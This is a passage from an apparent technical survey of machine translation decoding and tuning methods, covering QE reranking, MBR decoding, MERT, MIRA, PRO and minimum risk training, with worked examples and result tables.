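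Reranking takes less computation, which makes it practical for whole documents. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this between English and Japanese in *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*. With SLIDE, their best learned metric, choosing between two candidates raised the BLEURT score by 2.00 points on average, and choosing among 32 raised it by 5.09. The baseline was a single candidate, which for two of the three systems was a random sample, a weaker baseline than beam search. For the longest documents, the gain from 32 candidates was only 2.34. One reason is that CometKiwi can process at most 512 tokens of source and translation together. SLIDE gets around this limit by applying CometKiwi to a few sentences at a time and averaging the scores.

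The first QE metrics were poor rerankers. According to Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation*, early results were worse than beam search, especially because the metrics failed to notice hallucinations, which are fluent outputs unrelated to the source. Newer metrics do better. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis drew five candidates per sentence from TowerBase, a language model adapted for translation, and compared several methods from English to German:

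| Method | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 85.20 | 74.81 |
| MBR with COMET | 86.17 | 74.63 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi | 85.86 | 75.19 |

MBR decoding scores higher on the metric it used as its utility, and reranking scores higher on BLEURT, which neither method used. Five candidates is also a very small number for MBR decoding, because the same five must serve as the pseudo-references.

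### One metric or several

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* has the most detailed comparison. Fernandes and colleagues tested over 150 combinations of candidate generator, metric and ranking method on each of four datasets. They used large models that had won a WMT competition for two of the datasets, and small models trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs for the other two. They generated candidates with beam search, ancestral sampling or nucleus sampling. Ancestral samples usually led to worse results than ordinary beam search, regardless of the ranking method, so for the main experiments they used nucleus sampling with the large models and beam search with the small ones.

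They compared four rankers:

- The fixed reranker uses a single QE metric.
- The tuned reranker uses a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the model's log-probability. The weights are those that gave the best score on a reference-based metric, such as COMET, on a separate validation set.
- MBR decoding uses a reference-based metric as its utility.
- The two-stage ranker makes a shortlist with the tuned reranker and applies MBR decoding to it.

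The tuned reranker needs human references only to set its weights. After that, it can score a translation of any sentence.

Professional translators rated the outputs for 300 sentences per dataset on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better. The fixed reranker used COMET-QE, and the other methods used COMET. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than beam search.

| Output | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
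|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Fixed reranker | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Two-stage ranker | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

The fixed reranker improved the COMET score on all four datasets, but the translators rated its outputs below those of beam search on every one. The difference in ratings was negligible for the small English–German model and large for English–Russian. The COMET scores did not reflect the lower quality because COMET is closely related to COMET-QE. BLEU fell from 36.0 to 29.8 for the large English–German model, but it also falls when a method picks good paraphrases, so the drop alone could not show that the translations were worse.

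A second evaluation, using MQM annotation of the large models' outputs, confirmed the result. Fernandes and colleagues converted the scores so that higher is better, unlike in the other MQM results given here. For English–Russian, beam search scored 79.8, the fixed reranker 76.3, the tuned reranker 86.0 and the two-stage ranker 86.8. The annotators found 80 critical errors in the fixed reranker's output, 49 in beam search's and 45 in the tuned reranker's. For English–German, the tuned reranker scored highest (96.2), but no method was significantly better than beam search (95.7).

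Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates makes a metric's rare mistakes more likely to affect the result. If a metric badly overrates one candidate in a hundred, a list of 200 will contain at least one overrated candidate about 87% of the time, and that candidate may well be chosen. A weighted combination of metrics is less prone to this error, because a candidate must score well on several metrics, which may misjudge different candidates. Including the model's log-probability probably helps too, since it lowers the score of very unlikely outputs.

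The tuned reranker was rated higher than MBR decoding for both German models and about the same for the other two. The comparison is slightly uneven because the rerankers chose among 200 candidates and MBR decoding among 50.

### Shared errors and the metric's own errors

The earlier example with three candidates shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose a QE metric scores A, B and C at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.85.

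| Candidate | Probability | Expected utility | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.40** | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.35 | **0.63** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.61 | **0.85** |

MAP decoding picks A, MBR decoding picks B, and reranking picks C. Which of them is right depends on facts that are not in the table. B and C are worded almost alike. Suppose the only difference is that C translates a "not" in the source and B omits it, and that A, though worded differently, omits it too. The model then puts 75% of its probability on translations with the same serious error. MBR decoding repeats the error because it compares the candidates only with each other. The QE metric takes the source sentence as input, so it can favour C for including the "not".

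Suppose instead that B and C differ in a number. The number is 50 in the source and in A and B, but 15 in C, which reads a little more smoothly. If the metric is sensitive to style but not to numbers, it could produce the same scores as before. This time reranking introduces an error that the model makes only a quarter of the time, and MBR decoding avoids it.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from general language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and chose among them with a version of CometKiwi. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese segments for each model. Choosing among 1,024 candidates instead of taking a single sample raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest, compared with 73.5 for the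 human translations.

For English–Icelandic, the candidates were often bad, with words from unrelated languages such as Chinese mixed in, and CometKiwi did not reliably penalise this. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose, including those that use a reference. The word-overlap metrics were more reliable here, because a Chinese word cannot match anything in an Icelandic reference.

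Other scores have failed for different reasons. Och and colleagues hoped that a parser's probability would identify grammatical translations. But the parser gave the system's output a higher average log-probability (−147.2) than the human translations (−154.9), probably because the system used more common words. Mrozinski and colleagues prompted a language model to list a translation's errors and computed a score from the list. If the model returned a malformed answer with no errors listed, the translation counted as perfect. When they reranked candidates from one of their translation models this way, the COMET score rose from 72.6 to 72.9 with two candidates, then fell to 71.3 with 32.

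The two kinds of score fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The two-stage ranker does this in sequence. Zhang and colleagues do it in one step by adding each candidate's similarity to the rest of the list as extra features in a reranker. On five Chinese–English test sets, this raised BLEU by 0.40 to 0.53 over the statistical system's own choice, and it beat MBR decoding on four of them. The gain disappeared when they kept the old features' weights fixed and tuned only the new ones.

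### The best candidate in the list

Neither method can return a translation better than the best candidate in the list. Researchers measure this limit with an oracle, which uses the human references to pick the candidate with the best score. The oracle gap is the difference between the oracle's score and the score of the system's ordinary output.

Och and colleagues tested the same Chinese–English system that Shen and colleagues worked with. The system's first choice scored 31.6 BLEU, and the oracle's choice from 1,024 candidates scored 45.3. The best reranker scored 32.9, closing less than a tenth of that gap.

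Much of that gap, though, arises because the oracle picks candidates that happen to use the same words as the references and is then scored against those same references. Och and colleagues therefore also picked candidates with one reference and scored them with the other three. The system's first choice then scored 28.3, the oracle 31.7 and human translators 35.8, so the gap between the first choice and the oracle shrank from 13.7 points to 3.4. The smaller figure may be too low, since a single reference is an imperfect guide to quality, but the larger one is certainly too high. The same problem affects the gap of more than 10 BLEU points that *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) reports for neural n-best lists with more than eight candidates.

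Speech recognition gives a cleaner measurement because there is normally only one correct transcript. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) reports that one recogniser got 6.02% of words wrong with its ordinary output, compared with 4.44% for the best of 16 candidates and 3.53% for the best of 128. Longer lists contained better candidates, but finding them would take a better score than the recogniser's own, whose correlation with the error rate weakened from −0.57 with four candidates to −0.27 with 128.

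One way past the limit is to build a new translation from parts of several candidates. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis give the example of a headline about a fire at a French chemical plant. One candidate has "in" where "at" would be more natural, while another has "at" but wrongly says that the fire was "cleared" instead of "extinguished". Their method, QE-fusion, starts from the candidate that CometKiwi rates highest, tries the alternatives wherever other candidates differ from it, and keeps the versions with the highest scores. With language models as translators, it had the best COMET or BLEURT score in 51 of 56 comparisons. It still depends on the QE metric, whose errors can affect the choice among alternatives at each place as well as the choice of starting candidate.

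### Best-of-n

Reranking random samples with a fixed score is the same procedure as best-of-n, the term Tan and colleagues use. The translation model generates the candidates but does not affect their scores. The number n sets the computing budget and limits how far the selected outputs can move from the model's own distribution. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model with about eight candidates roughly matched a single sample from a 72-billion-parameter model and needed about a quarter of the memory.

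Unlike a QE score, an MBR score depends on the model's probabilities, because the model supplies the pseudo-references as well as the candidates. If the model gave B a probability of 0.25 and C one of 0.35, instead of the other way round, their expected utilities would swap and MBR decoding would pick C, although the translations and their QE scores would be the same. The tuned reranker of Fernandes and colleagues depends partly on the model, since one of its features is the model's log-probability. The difference matters when developers train the model on the selected translations, because training changes a translation's MBR score unless they keep the pseudo-references fixed, but doesn't affect its QE score.

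## How did statistical systems learn from their own candidate lists?

Shen and colleagues' rerankers learned to choose from a list that a finished system had produced. Other methods used scored candidates to change the system itself, so that its next list would be better. In *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Neubig and Watanabe (2016) survey twelve years of such methods and report that nearly all modern statistical systems relied on one.

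### A weighted sum of features

Developers built a statistical system from several separate models. A translation model estimated, from a large collection of translated text, how often each source phrase corresponds to each target phrase. A language model estimated how probable the output was as a piece of English, whatever the source sentence. Each of these estimates is a feature, and a candidate's score is the weighted sum of its features, as in Shen and colleagues' reranker. But here the system also uses the score during its search, so the weights affect which candidates it finds. The scores can also be turned into probabilities:

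P(y | x) = exp(score(y)) / Σ exp(score(y′)), summed over all candidates y′

This is the log-linear model, so called because the logarithm of the probability is a linear function of the features, apart from a constant.

Setting the weights is called tuning. *An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2006) shows why it matters with a French–English system that translated "trente-cinq langues" as "five languages" when the weights were equal. The translation model gave "thirty-five" a probability of 0.279 and "five" a probability of 0.065, but the language model gave "five languages" a higher probability than "thirty-five languages". With equal weights, "five languages" scores higher overall if the language model rates it more than 4.3 times as probable. Tuning gave the translation model about twice the weight of the language model, which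 raised that threshold to about 18, and the system then translated the number correctly.

Developers tune on perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 sentences with human references, kept separate from the text used to build the models. The benefit varies widely. In *SampleRank Training for Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Haddow, Arun and Koehn, 2011), tuning raised the BLEU score of a French–English system from 29.4 to 32.5, but that of a similar German–English system only from 26.6 to 26.8.

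### The tuning loop

Most tuning methods share the same loop:

1. The system translates the tuning sentences with its current weights and returns an n-best list for each.
2. The new candidates join a pool that also holds the candidates from earlier rounds.
3. A metric, usually BLEU, compares the candidates with the references.
4. An optimiser changes the weights so that the system's scores agree better with the metric.
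5. The system translates the tuning sentences again with the new weights. The loop ends when no new candidates appear or after a fixed number of rounds.

Repeating the search matters because weights that work well on one list can work badly outside it. If the longest candidate in each list happens to be the best, the optimiser may reward length so strongly that the next search returns translations that are far too long. These join the pool with low BLEU scores, and the optimiser has to avoid them in the next round. Chiang (2012) ran this loop on an Arabic–English system in *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, and BLEU on separate development data rose from 10.6 after one round to 31.6 after two and 42.1 after six.

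The methods differ mainly in step 4.

### Minimum error rate training

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced minimum error rate training (MERT), which was the standard optimiser for many years. MERT searches for the weights that give the system's top-ranked candidates the best BLEU score on the tuning set. The other candidates matter only because different weights could rank them first.

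This objective is hard to optimise because it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. A small change to the weights usually leaves every top candidate in place, so BLEU stays the same. At certain points a different candidate moves into first place, and BLEU jumps. Och therefore varied the weights along a straight line and calculated exactly where the jumps occur.

*Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, with two French sentences, three candidate translations for each, and two features. If the second weight stays at 1 and the first weight, a, varies, each candidate's score is a straight line when plotted against a.

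| Source | Candidate | Features | Score with weights (a, 1) | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| il ne va pas | he goes not | (2, 4) | 2a + 4 | 0.28 |
| il ne va pas | he does not go | (3, 8) | 3a + 8 | 0.42 |
| il ne va pas | she not go | (6, 1) | 6a + 1 | 0.12 |
| je ne vais pas | I go not | (−3, −3) | −3a − 3 | 0.15 |
| je ne vais pas | we do not go | (1, −5) | a − 5 | 0.18 |
| je ne vais pas | I do not go | (−5, −3) | −5a − 3 | 0.34 |

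The top candidate changes only where two of these lines cross. For the first sentence, "he does not go" overtakes "he goes not" at a = −4, and "she not go" takes the lead at a = 2.33. For the second sentence, the lead changes at 0 and 0.5. These four points divide the line into five intervals:

| Value of a | Output for the first sentence | Output for the second sentence | Total metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
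| below −4 | he goes not | I do not go | 0.62 |
| −4 to 0 | he does not go | I do not go | 0.76 |
| 0 to 0.5 | he does not go | I go not | 0.57 |
| 0.5 to 2.33 | he does not go | we do not go | 0.60 |
| above 2.33 | she not go | we do not go | 0.30 |

All values of a between −4 and 0 are equally good, and no other value does better. A real tuning set has far more crossing points, and the program adds up BLEU's word-sequence counts instead of sentence scores, but the calculation is still exact.

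A line search finds the best point on one line, but the weights can vary in many directions. *Minimum Risk Annealing for Training Log-Linear Models* (Smith and Eisner, 2006) describes a version that searches along each weight in turn with the others held fixed, changes the weight that brings the largest improvement, and repeats. This procedure can get stuck at a point where changing any single weight doesn't help but changing several together would. Researchers therefore run it from several random starting points, 20 in Hopkins and May's experiments, and keep the best result.

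This works for a few dozen features at most. As the number of weights grows, searching along one line at a time takes longer and misses more good combinations. Cherry and Foster (2012) point out in *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation* that the usual protection against overfitting, a penalty on large weights, also fails with MERT. MERT can lower the penalty by shrinking every weight by the same factor, which changes neither the ranking nor BLEU.

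Hopkins and May tested the limit with artificial data. They invented a set of correct weights, gave random features to 100 candidates for each of 500 imaginary sentences, and scored the candidates with those weights. Recovering the weights is much easier than real tuning, but MERT rapidly failed at it as they increased the number of features from 10 towards 1,000. On real systems with hundreds or thousands of features, MERT's BLEU score was near zero in every round.

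MERT is also unstable. Cherry and Foster tuned each system five times, once on the full tuning set and four times on random subsets of about 90% of its sentences. For a Chinese–English system with only 18 features, the test scores after MERT had a standard deviation of 0.42 BLEU, while none of the seven other methods they tried exceeded 0.22. Many published improvements are no larger than MERT's standard deviation here, so a single MERT run can be misleading. According to *Parameter Tuning*, an online bibliography, Clark and colleagues recommended in 2011 that researchers run MERT three times and report the run with the median test score.

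### Minimising the expected loss

The jumps disappear if every candidate counts in proportion to its probability, instead of only the top one. The objective is then the expected loss, or risk:

Risk = Σ P_γ(y | x) × L(y), where P_γ(y | x) is proportional to exp(γ × score(y))

L(y) is the loss of candidate y against the human reference, and the sum covers the candidates in the pool. γ controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the top candidate. With weights of −2 and 1, the three candidates for "il ne va pas" score 0, 2 and −11. If γ is 0, they are equally probable and the expected metric score is 0.27. The expected score rises to 0.33 at γ = 0.1 and 0.40 at γ = 1. As γ grows further, the expected score approaches 0.42, the metric score of the top candidate, and the objective becomes the same as MERT's.

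Because the risk changes smoothly, an optimiser can follow its slope. With γ = 1, a small step changes each weight wₖ in proportion to

Σ P(y | x) × (u(y) − ū) × fₖ(x, y)

where fₖ(x, y) is the feature that wₖ multiplies, u(y) is the metric score of candidate y, and ū is the average metric score, weighted by probability. Candidates that are better than average pull the weights towards their own features, and candidates that are worse than average push the weights away from theirs. Researchers later trained whole neural networks with the same objective.

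Minimum risk training uses human references to change the model's weights, and the tuned system then outputs its most probable translation as usual. MBR decoding, despite the similar name, leaves the model unchanged and uses pseudo-references to choose an output. Pauls, DeNero and Klein (2009) matched training to decoding in *Consensus Training for Consensus Decoding in Machine Translation* by tuning a system on the expected word-sequence counts that MBR decoding over forests also uses.

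The risk still has local optima where an optimiser can get stuck. Smith and Eisner's remedy is annealing: they start with a nearly uniform distribution over the candidates, for which the risk surface is almost flat, and sharpen it gradually. Simply raising γ would not guarantee this, because only the product of γ and the weights affects the probabilities, and the optimiser could cancel a larger γ with smaller weights. They therefore reward the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly it is spread, and minimise

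Risk − T × entropy

Training starts with the temperature T at 100 or more and halves it at each step until it is close to zero. It then doubles γ repeatedly until the top candidate has nearly all the probability.

They tuned the eight weights of Pharaoh, a phrase-based translation system, on 200 sentences per language pair and tested them on 2,000 others. For comparison, they tried maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the best candidate in each list and treats the others as equally wrong.

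| Tuning method | Finnish–English | French–English | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.02 | 5.31 | 7.43 |
| MERT | 10.27 | 26.16 | 20.94 |
| Minimum risk annealing | 16.43 | 27.31 | 21.30 |

Annealing's BLEU gains are all statistically significant, even though it did not always score best on the tuning data. Smith and Eisner therefore think that its weights generalise better, perhaps because it learns from several good candidates per sentence. The large Finnish gain may have a simpler explanation, since annealing set a higher penalty on the number of words and the system tuned with MERT tended to produce longer translations.

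Later comparisons were less favourable to minimum risk training. In Chiang's Arabic–English test with 13 features, it scored 44.8 BLEU and MERT scored 45.2, a significant difference. Cherry and Foster's version, which did not use annealing, scored slightly below MERT on all three of their language pairs with seven features, but 0.3 to 0.9 BLEU above MERT with 18 features. The more lasting advantage of minimum risk training is that it can handle thousands of features.

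### Why not aim for the reference?

It might seem simpler to train the system to output the human reference. Liang and colleagues tried this with a perceptron, the same kind of algorithm that Shen and colleagues used for reranking. After each training sentence, it moves the weights towards the features of a target translation and away from those of the system's own output:

w ← w + f(target) − f(output)

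One difficulty is that the system often can't produce the reference translation. A phrase-based system can only combine phrase translations that it has stored, and human translators often translate less literally. Liang and colleagues' system could produce the reference for 1,296 of 5,000 training sentences if it had to translate the phrases in order, and for 1,601 if neighbouring phrases could swap places.

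Even a reachable reference can be a bad target. Chiang gives the example of an Arabic sentence that literally means "A piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel,' blocked his throat." The reference is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." Suppose the system has two bad rules. One translates the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel", and the other translates the word for "pretzel" as "became lodged in". The system can combine them to produce the reference exactly, but training towards it would strengthen both bad rules. The more literal translation would be a better target, because the system can produce it with correct rules.

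Liang and colleagues compared three ways to choose the target. Bold updating uses the reference and skips the sentence if the system can't produce it. Local updating uses the candidate with the highest BLEU score in the system's current n-best list. Hybrid updating uses the reference if it is reachable and the best candidate in the list otherwise. The BLEU scores on development data were:

| Phrase order | Bold | Local | Hybrid |
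|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source | 34.3 | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| Neighbouring phrases can swap | 33.5 | 34.7 | 33.6 |

Local updating has an advantage because it doesn't aim for the reference translation. Bold and hybrid updating do, and both do worse when phrases can swap, because the system then has more incorrect ways to produce the reference. Local updating can also learn from every sentence, but so can hybrid updating, so this doesn't explain the difference. Bold updating reached about 80 BLEU on its training data, compared with about 40 for local updating, so the system had learned to reproduce the references without learning to translate new sentences better.

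Liang and colleagues call local updating "dynamic reranking". Like a reranker, it learns to prefer the best candidate in a list, but the new weights also affect the next search, so later lists can contain better candidates. With 1.24 million features and no phrase reordering, their system scored 29.6 BLEU on the test set. Pharaoh, tuned with MERT and also without reordering, scored 28.8. The difference was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0585).

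### Hope and fear

Local updating depends on the length of the list. A short list may contain no good candidate, while a very long one may include the reference by a wrong route. Chiang's alternative takes both the system's score and BLEU into account. It selects two candidates for each sentence:

- The hope candidate has the highest value of score + BLEU. It is a good translation that the system can already produce fairly easily.
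- The fear candidate has the highest value of score − BLEU. It is a bad translation that the system is likely to output.

Here is an invented example, with both quantities on the same scale:

| Candidate | Score | BLEU | Score + BLEU | Score − BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, reached by bad rules | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Good literal translation | 0.8 | 0.6 | **1.4** | 0.2 |
| Fluent mistranslation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **0.8** |
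| Garbled translation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The hope candidate is the literal translation, and the fear candidate is the fluent mistranslation. Local updating would also choose the literal translation from a list of the two or three highest-scoring candidates, but it would choose the reference from a list of all four. The garbled translation has the lowest BLEU score, but the system is unlikely to output it, so training against it would help little.

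Chiang combined these candidates with the Margin Infused Relaxed Algorithm (MIRA), which Watanabe and colleagues had applied to translation in 2007. In its simplest form, MIRA makes the smallest change to the weights that puts the hope candidate ahead of the fear candidate by at least their difference in BLEU, with a cap on the size of each step. In the example, the required lead is 0.4, and the hope candidate is 0.2 behind. MIRA updates the weights after each sentence rather than after the whole tuning set. Chiang also searched for the two candidates in the system's whole translation forest, because an n-best list covers only a small part of it.

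With 13 features, MIRA scored 44.9 BLEU on the Arabic–English test set and MERT scored 45.2, a difference that was not significant. Chiang then added between 10,000 and 20,000 features for individual words and word pairs. The best result was 47.6, 2.4 points above MERT with the small feature set. This gain did not come from hope and fear candidates alone. With the same kind of candidates and the larger feature set, plain gradient descent scored 45.2 and MIRA 45.9. MIRA rose to 47.3 when parallel processors shared their candidates, and to 47.6 when it also adapted the step size for each weight.

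Chiang also varied the weight given to BLEU in choosing the hope candidate. A higher weight sped up early progress but generally lowered the final score, which again suggests that the candidate closest to the reference is not the best target.

### Pairwise ranking optimisation

MIRA was hard to implement, particularly across many processors. Among the statistical translation papers at a major 2010 conference, Hopkins and May found one that tuned with MIRA and 15 that cited MERT. Their method, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), keeps MERT's loop and replaces only the optimiser. It trains the system to rank pairs of candidates in the same order as the metric. Shen and colleagues had also trained their reranker on pairs, but their candidate lists never changed.

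A round of PRO goes as follows:

1. The system adds its 1,500 best candidates for each tuning sentence to the pool.
2. For each sentence, the program draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates from the pool. Using every possible pair would produce billions of examples.
3. It scores both candidates with BLEU+1, a version of BLEU for single sentences that adds one to the counts so that a missing match doesn't reduce the score to zero.
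4. It discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05 and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. Hopkins and May wanted the system to tell good translations from bad ones, not to learn tiny distinctions.
5. It subtracts one candidate's features from the other's and labels the result "+" if the first candidate is better and "−" if it is worse. It also adds the reverse subtraction with the opposite label, so that the two classes are equally large.
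6. An ordinary linear classifier learns to predict the labels, and its weights serve as translation weights.
7. The program takes 10% of the new weights and 90% of the previous ones, which keeps the system from changing too abruptly, and the next round begins.

In the earlier example, "he goes not" has the features (2, 4) and a higher metric score than "she not go", which has (6, 1). The pair produces two training examples, (−4, 3) with the label "+" and (4, −3) with the label "−". With weights of −2 and 1, the first example scores (−2) × (−4) + 1 × 3 = 11. This is the difference between the two candidates' scores under those weights, so classifying the example correctly is the same as ranking the pair correctly.

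The classifier that Hopkins and May used minimises a logistic loss, which for each pair is proportional to

log(1 + exp(score(worse) − score(better)))

The loss is large when the worse candidate scores higher and approaches zero as the better candidate's lead in score grows. DPO, a later method for training language models on preference pairs, uses a loss of the same form.

On the artificial data that defeated MERT, PRO recovered the correct weights almost perfectly with up to 1,000 features. Hopkins and May then tested it on real phrase-based and syntax-based systems. The basic sets had 15 or 19 features, and the extended sets had between 277 and 6,333. These are BLEU scores on the test data:

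| System | MERT, basic | MIRA, basic | PRO, basic | MIRA, extended | PRO, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu–English, phrases | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Arabic–English, phrases | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 41.9 |
| Chinese–English, phrases | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| Urdu–English, syntax | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Arabic–English, syntax | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
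| Chinese–English, syntax | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 23.5 |

PRO was never more than 0.1 points behind another method, and it was at least as good as MIRA on every extended feature set. The comparison used a simplified version of MIRA that took its candidates from 30-best lists, which had lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.3 BLEU in other tests. PRO was also more stable than MERT. Over five repetitions of one Urdu–English experiment, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.05 for PRO and 0.13 for MERT.

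Cherry and Foster compared eight tuning methods on three language pairs, and their results were less favorable to PRO. The methods included a version of MIRA that works inside MERT's loop and takes its candidates from lattices. The large feature set had up to 6,848 features, too many for MERT.

| Tuning method | French–English, 18 features | French–English, large set | English–French, 18 features | English–French, large set | Chinese–English, 18 features | Chinese–English, large set |
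|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | 40.29 | – | 40.02 | – | 31.58 | – |
| PRO | 40.50 | 40.59 | 40.05 | 40.01 | 32.30 | 32.83 |
| Minimum risk | 40.57 | 40.60 | 40.30 | 40.47 | 32.52 | 32.79 |
| MIRA with lattices | 40.65 | 40.78 | 40.45 | 40.59 | 32.77 | 32.82 |

MIRA with lattices was the most consistent. PRO did well for Chinese–English but gained nothing over MERT for English–French. Cherry and Foster suggest that one weakness of PRO may be that it gives equal credit to every correctly ranked pair, although only the top of the ranking affects the output. They also could not find settings for Hopkins and May's main sampling procedure that worked for all three language pairs, so they used an alternative that Hopkins and May had described. Most of the improvement over MERT was present with only 18 features, so the better optimisers contributed more than the thousands of extra features.

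All of these comparisons used BLEU for both tuning and testing. They show which optimiser raises BLEU most reliably, but not whether readers would prefer the translations.

### Fixed features and human references

Tuning changes how much the system relies on each feature, but not the features themselves. If the translation model has learned a wrong probability for a phrase, tuning can only make all the model's probabilities count for more or less. Liang and colleagues partly got around this by giving individual phrase pairs their own weights. Their basic system translated "y a-t-il des observations ?" as "are there any of comments ?". Training lowered the weight for translating "y a-t-il" as "are there any" and raised the weight for "are there", and the output became "are there any comments ?". But the researchers had to decide in advance which kinds of features to add, and the system could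 still only combine phrases it had already stored.

The methods also need a human reference for every tuning sentence, because the loss compares each candidate with that reference. About a thousand sentences are enough to set a dozen weights but can be too few to set thousands. When Hopkins and May expanded the phrase-based Urdu–English system from 15 to 2,250 features, PRO's BLEU score rose from 20.4 to 21.6 on the 923 tuning sentences but fell from 18.2 to 18.1 on the test set.

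## Does training a neural translator on scored samples work?

Tuning a statistical system changes the weights of features that its developers chose beforehand. A neural translation model has no such features. Its millions of parameters jointly determine every probability, and developers usually set them by maximum likelihood. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a whole network on the expected loss of its own candidates instead. (Shiqi Shen, the first author, is not the Shen of the 2004 reranking experiments.)

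They wanted to fix two faults of maximum likelihood training that Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues had pointed out. One is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from the reference's previous tokens, but when it translates, it predicts from its own, which may be wrong. The other is that maximum likelihood scores single tokens, while BLEU and human readers assess whole sentences.

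### The expected loss over a sample

Minimum risk training (MRT) minimises the expected loss, as in statistical tuning. The sum again covers only a list of candidates, S, which now comes from sampling:

Risk = Σ Q(y | x) × L(y), summed over all y in S

L(y) is the loss of candidate y against the reference, usually the negative of its sentence-level BLEU score. Q is the model's distribution, restricted to the list and rescaled to sum to one:

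Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, summed over all y′ in S

Shen and colleagues drew 100 random samples for each source sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference. Larger samples did not help significantly.

A simple example of the objective uses three candidates and four models that assign them different probabilities. For simplicity, the three candidates are the only possible translations and α is 1.

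| Candidate | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| y₂ | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| y₃ | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Model 1 ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order and has the highest risk. Models 3 and 4 both rank them correctly, but model 4 has a lower risk because it puts more probability on the best candidate.

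The exponent α controls how sharp Q is, as γ did in tuning statistical systems. If the log-probabilities of two candidates differ by 20, one is about 485 million times as probable as the other. With α = 1, the more probable candidate gets practically all the weight. With α = 0.1, it gets 7.4 times the weight of the other, and with α = 0.005 only 1.1 times. On development data, α = 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically, 0.005 improved it, and 0.0001 did worse than 0.005. The best setting therefore made Q almost uniform, so improbable candidates could also influence training.

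### The gradient

To reduce the risk, an optimiser needs to know how it changes with the model's parameters. Write ∇ for the derivative with respect to those parameters. The definition of Q gives

log Q(y) = α log P(y) − log Σ P(y′)^α

and therefore

∇ log Q(y) = α × (∇ log P(y) − Σ Q(y′) ∇ log P(y′)).

The derivative of Q(y) is Q(y) × ∇ log Q(y), so the derivative of the risk is Σ Q(y) × L(y) × ∇ log Q(y). Substituting the previous line and collecting the terms gives

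∇ Risk = α × Σ Q(y) × (L(y) − L̄) × ∇ log P(y)

where L̄ is the average loss under Q. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. It raises the log-probability of candidates whose loss is below average and lowers that of candidates whose loss is above average. The log-linear models of statistical translation have the same rule, with a feature value in place of ∇ log P(y).

For model 1 in the example, the average loss is −0.50. Candidate y₁ has a weight of 0.2 × (−1.0 + 0.5) = −0.10, so training makes it more probable. Candidate y₂ has a weight of 0.5 × (−0.3 + 0.5) = +0.10, so training makes it less probable. The loss of y₃ equals the average, so its weight is zero. For model 4, the average has improved to −0.83, and y₃ now has a weight of 0.2 × (−0.5 + 0.83) = +0.07. Training now makes y₃ less probable, although its loss has not changed, because the model's typical output is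 better.

The formula contains the loss but not its derivative, so it works with any metric, including BLEU. Because α multiplies the whole sum, a very small α leaves almost no gradient. If all the candidates have the same loss, every weight is zero and the model doesn't change.

### The first results

Shen and colleagues first trained a recurrent neural network by maximum likelihood, which took about 20 hours on 20 graphics processors before the BLEU score on development data peaked and began to fall. They then continued from the best version with MRT for about 30 hours. For comparison, they tuned Moses, a phrase-based statistical system, with MERT. These are the BLEU scores on five Chinese–English test sets:

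| Test set | Moses | Neural, maximum likelihood | Neural, MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 32.49 | 35.13 | 40.36 |
| 2003 | 32.40 | 33.73 | 40.93 |
| 2004 | 33.38 | 34.58 | 41.37 |
| 2005 | 30.20 | 31.76 | 38.81 |
| 2008 | 25.28 | 23.57 | 29.23 |

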